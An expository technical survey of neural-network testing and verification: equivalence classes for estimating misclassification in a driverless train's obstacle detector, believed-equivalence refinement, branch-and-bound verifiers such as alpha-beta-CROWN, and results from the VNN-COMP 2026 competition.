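*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) proposes using classes to estimate how often a network fails. The application is a driverless freight train that has to detect obstacles on the track. The dangerous error is a false negative, where the network reports a clear track despite an obstacle.

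The train's safety case must include a number for this error. In one calculation, each of two independent channels in a detection module misses an obstacle with a probability of 4%, and an obstacle or degraded data occurs twice a day. One module then causes about 1.3 · 10⁻⁴ hazards per hour, far above the limit of 10⁻⁷. Three independent modules that must all agree reduce the rate to 3.4 · 10⁻¹⁰. This reduction depends on the modules being independent. If the same image caused all three modules to miss an obstacle, the additional two would not help.

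To derive the classes, Peleska and colleagues write the network as a chain of its layers. If p₁ to p_k are the probabilities that the network assigns to k labels, they add one more function for each label j:

$$\Omega_j(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

Ω_j is 0 exactly where no label has a higher probability than j. One can find directions in which the function stays constant by multiplying the derivatives of the layers. Two inputs belong to the same class if a chain of straight lines connects them and Ω_j stays 0 along the chain. A class can therefore span any number of activation regions.

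In practice, they compare each new image with earlier ones that have the same label. If the label stays the same along a straight line to one of them, the new image joins its class. Otherwise, the new image starts its own class. This can create more classes than necessary, because a later image might have connected two of them, but they report that this rarely happens.

The classes must also separate inputs the network gets right from those it gets wrong. In the alarm network, four activation regions cover the positive inputs. Merging them by outcome gives three classes: silence at low sums, alarm at middle sums and silence at high sums. Splitting off the false alarms at either end of the middle class then gives five classes.

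For images, no requirement provides these additional borders. A straight line between two photographs passes through unlabelled blends of both. Two correctly labelled images can therefore share a class that also contains errors. Peleska and colleagues state that one wrong member makes the whole class wrong, but a tester can check for wrong members only among labelled images.

The statistical part starts from the share of images in each class. The tester runs new images through the network, assigns each to a known class or a new one, and updates the shares. Simulated random draws from these shares then give an upper bound on the probability that an image falls into an unseen class. The method estimates the probability of a dangerous error and gives an upper confidence limit for it at a chosen level, such as 95%.

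If a class has probability p, the chance that n independent images all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test with 10,000 images therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one image from a class with probability 0.03%, but it could easily miss rarer classes. The calculation also assumes that each kind of image is as frequent in the test set as it would be in front of the train.

The trial used MNIST, with the digits 0, 1 and 2 standing for three types of obstacle and 3 to 9 for a clear track. The network had one convolutional filter, a pooling layer and 128 more neurons. Apart from a few misclassified images, all 60,000 training images fell into five classes, two for the digit 1 and one for each other label. Finding the classes took between 6 minutes and 3.4 hours per label, with the labels processed in parallel.

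This is a large reduction, since most trained networks put almost every MNIST image in its own region. But the classes add little information beyond the labels, and testing one image from each would have missed nearly everything of interest. Six training images were dangerous errors, a rate of 0.01% (given as 0.1% in the report). Of the 10,000 test images, 52 were dangerous errors, or 0.52%, so the rate was about 50 times as high on new images.

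An ordinary binomial calculation without classes gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.66% for this network. Peleska and colleagues prefer the method with classes because it is meant to show that the tests have covered the network's internal structure. With only five classes, that coverage is modest. A trial on handwritten digits can't support their conclusion that the network is suitable for a train's detection system. No public collection of railway obstacle images existed when they wrote the report.

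### Splitting classes when a test contradicts them

In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) work in the opposite direction. They start with categories experts consider relevant, such as day or night and whether there is a vehicle ahead. Each combination is a class. The experts believe that the system behaves the same way throughout the class, and the belief stands as long as all tests in it give the same result.

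Suppose a detector has found the vehicle ahead in every daytime test but then misses a white truck in heavy snow. If the detector is at fault, the developers repair it. If they decide the class was too coarse, they refine it by splitting an existing category, for example by separating white vehicles from others, or by adding a new category for snow.

Covering every combination quickly becomes impossible, since 50 categories with two values each give 2⁵⁰ classes. Cheng and Yan therefore suggest covering every combination of values for any two categories, which takes at most 4,900 tests in this case. Adding snow as another category requires at most 100 more tests, because snow has to occur with each of the 100 existing values.

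For networks with numerical inputs, a program splits the classes automatically. Each input starts as one interval. When two tests in the same class give different results, the program moves from the new test towards its nearest neighbours in small steps until the result changes, and cuts an interval there. For a ReLU network with a linear evaluation, it could instead find the best cut exactly by mixed-integer programming, but this is too slow for large networks.

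Cheng and Yan tried this on a lane-keeping network with six inputs and a cruise-control network with three varying inputs. They counted two tests as alike if their outputs fell into the same range out of five, such as "strong left". After 80,000 tests, the lane-keeping inputs were divided into 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. New cuts had become rare because, they explain, most new tests agreed with the existing ones.

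However, these intervals combine into 11.7 million classes, so at least 99% of them contained no test. A test that lands in an empty class counts as consistent because there is no earlier test for it to contradict. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the classes are uniform. The cruise-control network had about 107,000 classes after 10,000 tests, so at least 90% of those were empty too.

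The number of classes grows so fast because each cut runs through the whole input space. One more cut in the first lane-keeping input would add 285,120 classes, although only one class had caused the problem. The number also depends on the order of cutting. After 1,000 tests, the program had made 50,960 classes when it tried the inputs from first to last, but 15,552 in the reverse order.

### Comparing the four approaches

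| Approach | Number of classes | Exactness | Meaning to a person | Evidence beyond small image sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial patterns | Few, but many inputs may fit none | Label is certain once a verifier has proved the pattern | Clear ranges for a few inputs, unclear for images | ACAS Xu; only estimates for VGG-19 |
| Decision graph | One per outcome, with up to one path per region | Exact | Clear if the paths are short | Suits controllers with few inputs; too large for image networks |
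| Bremen method | Five on MNIST | Label checked along lines; correctness known only for labelled images | Little beyond the label | None; the trial used only MNIST |
| Believed equivalence | From a few to millions | Valid only for the tests so far | Clear if experts choose the categories | Two driving controllers, without camera images |

Believed equivalence is the only one of the four that starts from what the system is supposed to do. It lacks proof, which partial patterns can supply. For a controller with few inputs, a tester could take the classes from the requirement, look for a proven pattern inside each class, and use the remaining tests on inputs that no pattern covers.

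## Verifying a property over all regions without listing them

A tester who only wants to know whether a requirement holds everywhere doesn't need a list of regions. A verifier uses the same partition but splits the inputs along a neuron's border only when it can't reach an answer otherwise.

### Bounding, fixing and splitting

The verifier starts with a set of inputs, usually a box, and a requirement on the output. It then works in a loop:

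1. Compute a lower and an upper bound on what each neuron can receive over the set.
2. Fix every neuron whose bounds have the same sign as on or off. The others are unstable.
3. Bound the output. If every value within the bounds meets the requirement, this part is finished.
4. Otherwise, run some inputs from the part. If one of them breaks the requirement, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
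5. If no counterexample turns up, choose an unstable neuron, separate the inputs that switch it on from those that switch it off, and return to step 1 with each half.

This procedure is called branch and bound. Once a part has no unstable neurons left, it lies inside a single activation region, where a linear program gives the exact answer.

In the three-neuron example, suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the output f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ must not exceed 1.1. The neurons h₁ and h₂ are on throughout this box. The input to h₃ is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so h₃ is unstable and only its border crosses the box. Adding the extreme values of the terms gives f ≤ 0.6 + 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, which is too high to prove the requirement.

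The verifier therefore splits on h₃. With h₃ off, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1 and f = x₁ + x₂, so f is at most 1. With h₃ on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 and f = 2 − x₁ − x₂, so f is again at most 1. Both halves meet the requirement. The verifier needs the inequality that the split adds, because each formula reaches 1.2 over the whole box.

A better bound makes even this split unnecessary. Whatever number z a ReLU receives, its output is at least z/2. Applying this to h₃ gives

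$$f = x_1 + x_2 - 2h_3 \;\le\; x_1 + x_2 - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) = 1$$

This one line of algebra covers both regions. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower bound on the ReLU, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give 1.2 again. Much of the progress in verification has come from choosing such slopes well.

### Why the cost varies so much

A bound that holds on both sides of one border can also hold across many. Suppose an image classifier's last hidden layer has 40 unstable neurons over an input set. With all of them off, the correct label leads its nearest rival by at least 1, and each neuron can reduce that lead by at most 0.01. Together they can reduce it by at most 0.4, so the lead is at least 0.6 everywhere in the set. The verifier needs no splits, although the set may contain 2⁴⁰ activation regions, more than a trillion.

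If the bounds are too loose, each split can double the number of parts, so k unstable neurons can produce 2^k parts. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the computation needed for complete verification as exponential in the number of unstable neurons. A larger input set usually makes more neurons unstable, so verifying it can take much more computation.

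How hard a property is to verify also depends on how the network is built. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, and this makes the same property harder to prove.

A verifier's success also depends on where it cuts the input space. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give the example of a network that computes x + max(0, y − x), the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, but if a verifier keeps halving the range of x towards 1, its upper bound is still about 1.001 after ten halvings and never reaches 1. A single cut along the neuron's border, x = y, is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

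Their tool, DCut, makes such cuts. In 93.5% of cases on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, it needed fewer parts than ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. In one case DCut finished 64 parts, while ReluVal finished 33,000. But DCut was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because its cuts require solving linear programs. These networks have five inputs, and with so few, making many simple cuts can take less time than making a few that need linear programs.

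### From Reluplex to today's verifiers

Reluplex, published in 2017, was one of the first programs to attempt exhaustive proofs about ReLU networks. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving linear programs. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021, *DISCO Verification*). Marabou is its successor.

Another early approach was mixed-integer programming, with the same encoding that Serra and colleagues used to count regions. The tester adds the opposite of the requirement, for example f > 1.1, and runs the solver to find any solution instead of counting patterns. A solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the requirement holds.

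The strongest current verifiers calculate linear bounds on a GPU and split the problem into subproblems only when the bounds are too loose. The best known is α,β-CROWN. The α part adjusts the slopes of the lower bounds by gradient ascent, and the β part includes the inequalities from earlier splits in the bounds, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a linear program for each subproblem. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming. Another verifier, PyRAT, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

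The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT took one to three seconds on each of the first 45.

### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the results of the yearly verification competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools took part. The regular track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a requirement over a set of inputs and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

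The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Cersyve (safety of controllers) | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| SafeNLP (sentence vectors) | 30 | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 784 or 3,072 | 0.6 or 1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 84% |
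| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 89% |
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The networks in the last rows have too many regions to list, but size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. VGG-16 is by far the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of the VGG-16 problems, some of which allow changes to only a few pixels.

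The overall share of 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. SafeNLP supplies almost a third of them, and without it the share is 91%. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks lower the share because they leave out images that a simple bound can handle. α,β-CROWN solved only 63% of a benchmark that deliberately includes many problems it had previously failed to finish in 1,000 seconds.

The competition also includes 100 networks that encode random logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. The worst-case results come from problems of this kind, but four tools solved all 100 cases, so exponential worst-case running time doesn't make every such network difficult to verify.

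A verifier's answer can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, but none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. They can catch a false proof only if someone finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems and α,β-CROWN for 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the scores don't show whether ACT's additional proofs are sound.

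One remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues warn in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such proofs tend to be extremely large. The competition's organisers want to require these proofs in the long term.

Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while the deployed network rounds. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to satisfy the original requirement with no tolerance, in one fixed software environment, to overturn another tool's proof.

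### When listing the regions is faster

For some networks with few inputs, listing the regions and proving the requirement in each is faster. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a program that splits the input space neuron by neuron. They point out that the tester can reuse the list for other requirements, whereas a branch-and-bound search has to start again. They also suggest that if most inputs fall into a few regions, proving the requirement only in those regions could be a reasonable compromise. That compromise won't work for typical image classifiers, because almost every image has its own region.

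Yarbrough and colleagues use their tool Hyperlyve to prove that a system returns to its resting state. They train a ReLU network V that behaves like a measure of energy. It must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decrease as the system moves. If the state x changes at the rate g(x), the last condition is

$$\nabla V(x) \cdot g(x) < 0$$

Inside one region the gradient ∇V is constant, so only g, which describes the system's motion, still varies. Because V is affine in the region, checking that V is positive at the corners is enough. Hyperlyve then computes bounds on the expression above, splitting the region further if necessary. It therefore needs branch and bound only for g, whereas a whole-domain verifier has to bound V and g together.

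In their comparison, Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, and α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also had a data-centre GPU. These are the times in seconds for functions V that meet the conditions, with a limit of one hour:

| System | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, small domain | 2 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Polynomial system, large domain | 2 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
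| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model, 3 nodes | 3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model, 4 nodes | 4 | 15.5 | over 1 h | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model, 5 nodes | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 h | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model, 6 nodes | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 h | 3.4 |
| Epidemic models, 7 to 10 nodes | 7–10 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2–3.3 |

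Vibecheck was faster on the Lorenz system and almost as fast on the pendulum. In six of the ten cases where V was faulty and one counterexample was enough, a whole-domain verifier was the fastest, though never by more than half a second. On a nearly correct function for the robot arm, however, Hyperlyve found a counterexample in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck ran out of time.

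Hyperlyve can also continue after the first failure and return a counterexample from every faulty region, which gives the next round of training much more data. On an early function for the Lorenz system, it found 221 counterexamples in under 12 seconds.

A separate comparison includes V's training time. Fossil, which checks the whole domain with a logic solver, was faster than Hyperlyve on the epidemic models with three nodes (2.6 seconds against 7.0) and four nodes (3.1 against 6.3). With eight or more nodes, Fossil reached the one-hour limit.

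These results favour region lists partly because the networks are small. In the comparison that includes training, they had between 37 and about 11,000 regions, so a whole-domain verifier could save little work by skipping some. The requirement is also unusually hard to prove with loose bounds, because the rate of change approaches zero near the resting state, and the three tools in the table above had to prove it was negative everywhere except within 10⁻⁶ of that point.

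In VNN-COMP, by contrast, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems in a stability benchmark for a simulated quadrotor. Those problems cover only ring-shaped sets around the resting state, and a ReLU network models the quadrotor's motion. Either difference could explain the better result.

Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking either condition on V is co-NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist. Checking that V is positive is easy given the corners of all the regions, so the difficulty lies in finding the regions.

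### What a proof needs

A tester can use an equivalence class without a complete specification, by choosing an input and asking an expert for the right answer. A verifier can't consult an expert about infinitely many inputs. It needs a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs P, both in mathematical form, and then tries to prove that

$$f(x) \in P \quad \text{for every } x \in D$$

A controller's inputs are usually quantities such as distance, speed and angle, whose ranges follow from the equipment and the situation. Its requirement can often be written as a few inequalities, such as those defining which advice an ACAS Xu network must not give while another aircraft approaches. A neural network from Collins Aerospace that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts has rules of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the prediction must lie in that one".

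Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of pedestrians, so researchers verify image classifiers against the substitute oracle they also use in testing, which requires an image close to a labelled one to get the same label. Each labelled image gives one input set, a perturbation ball, which contains all images that differ from it by at most ε at each pixel.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note that developers would like to check all relevant balls, but that no formal description of these exists. Developers instead check the balls around a test set's images, which gives no guarantee for other images.

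The gaps between the balls are large. Even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof for one test image with ε = 0.1 therefore never covers another.

Even these small sets take a lot of computation to check. One CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to make proofs easier, labels 83.5% of test images correctly. With ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct throughout the set for 66.0%, and for 6.6% it reached no answer within 1,000 seconds.

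Activation patterns can make it faster to check many balls. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen group images with similar patterns and verify their balls together from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof fails, their tool removes the suspect ball, checks it separately and continues with the rest. This was 2.3 times as fast on average as checking the balls one at a time, but the proofs don't cover any more images.

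Some benchmarks use physical changes instead of arbitrary pixel changes. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves by a tiny amount, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 problems.

The competition's traffic-sign benchmark is closer to what a carmaker needs. Its networks use two-valued activations instead of ReLUs, so they lack the linear regions described here, but the requirement is the usual one that the classification stay the same throughout a perturbation ball. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and no tool proved the property for any of the other nine.
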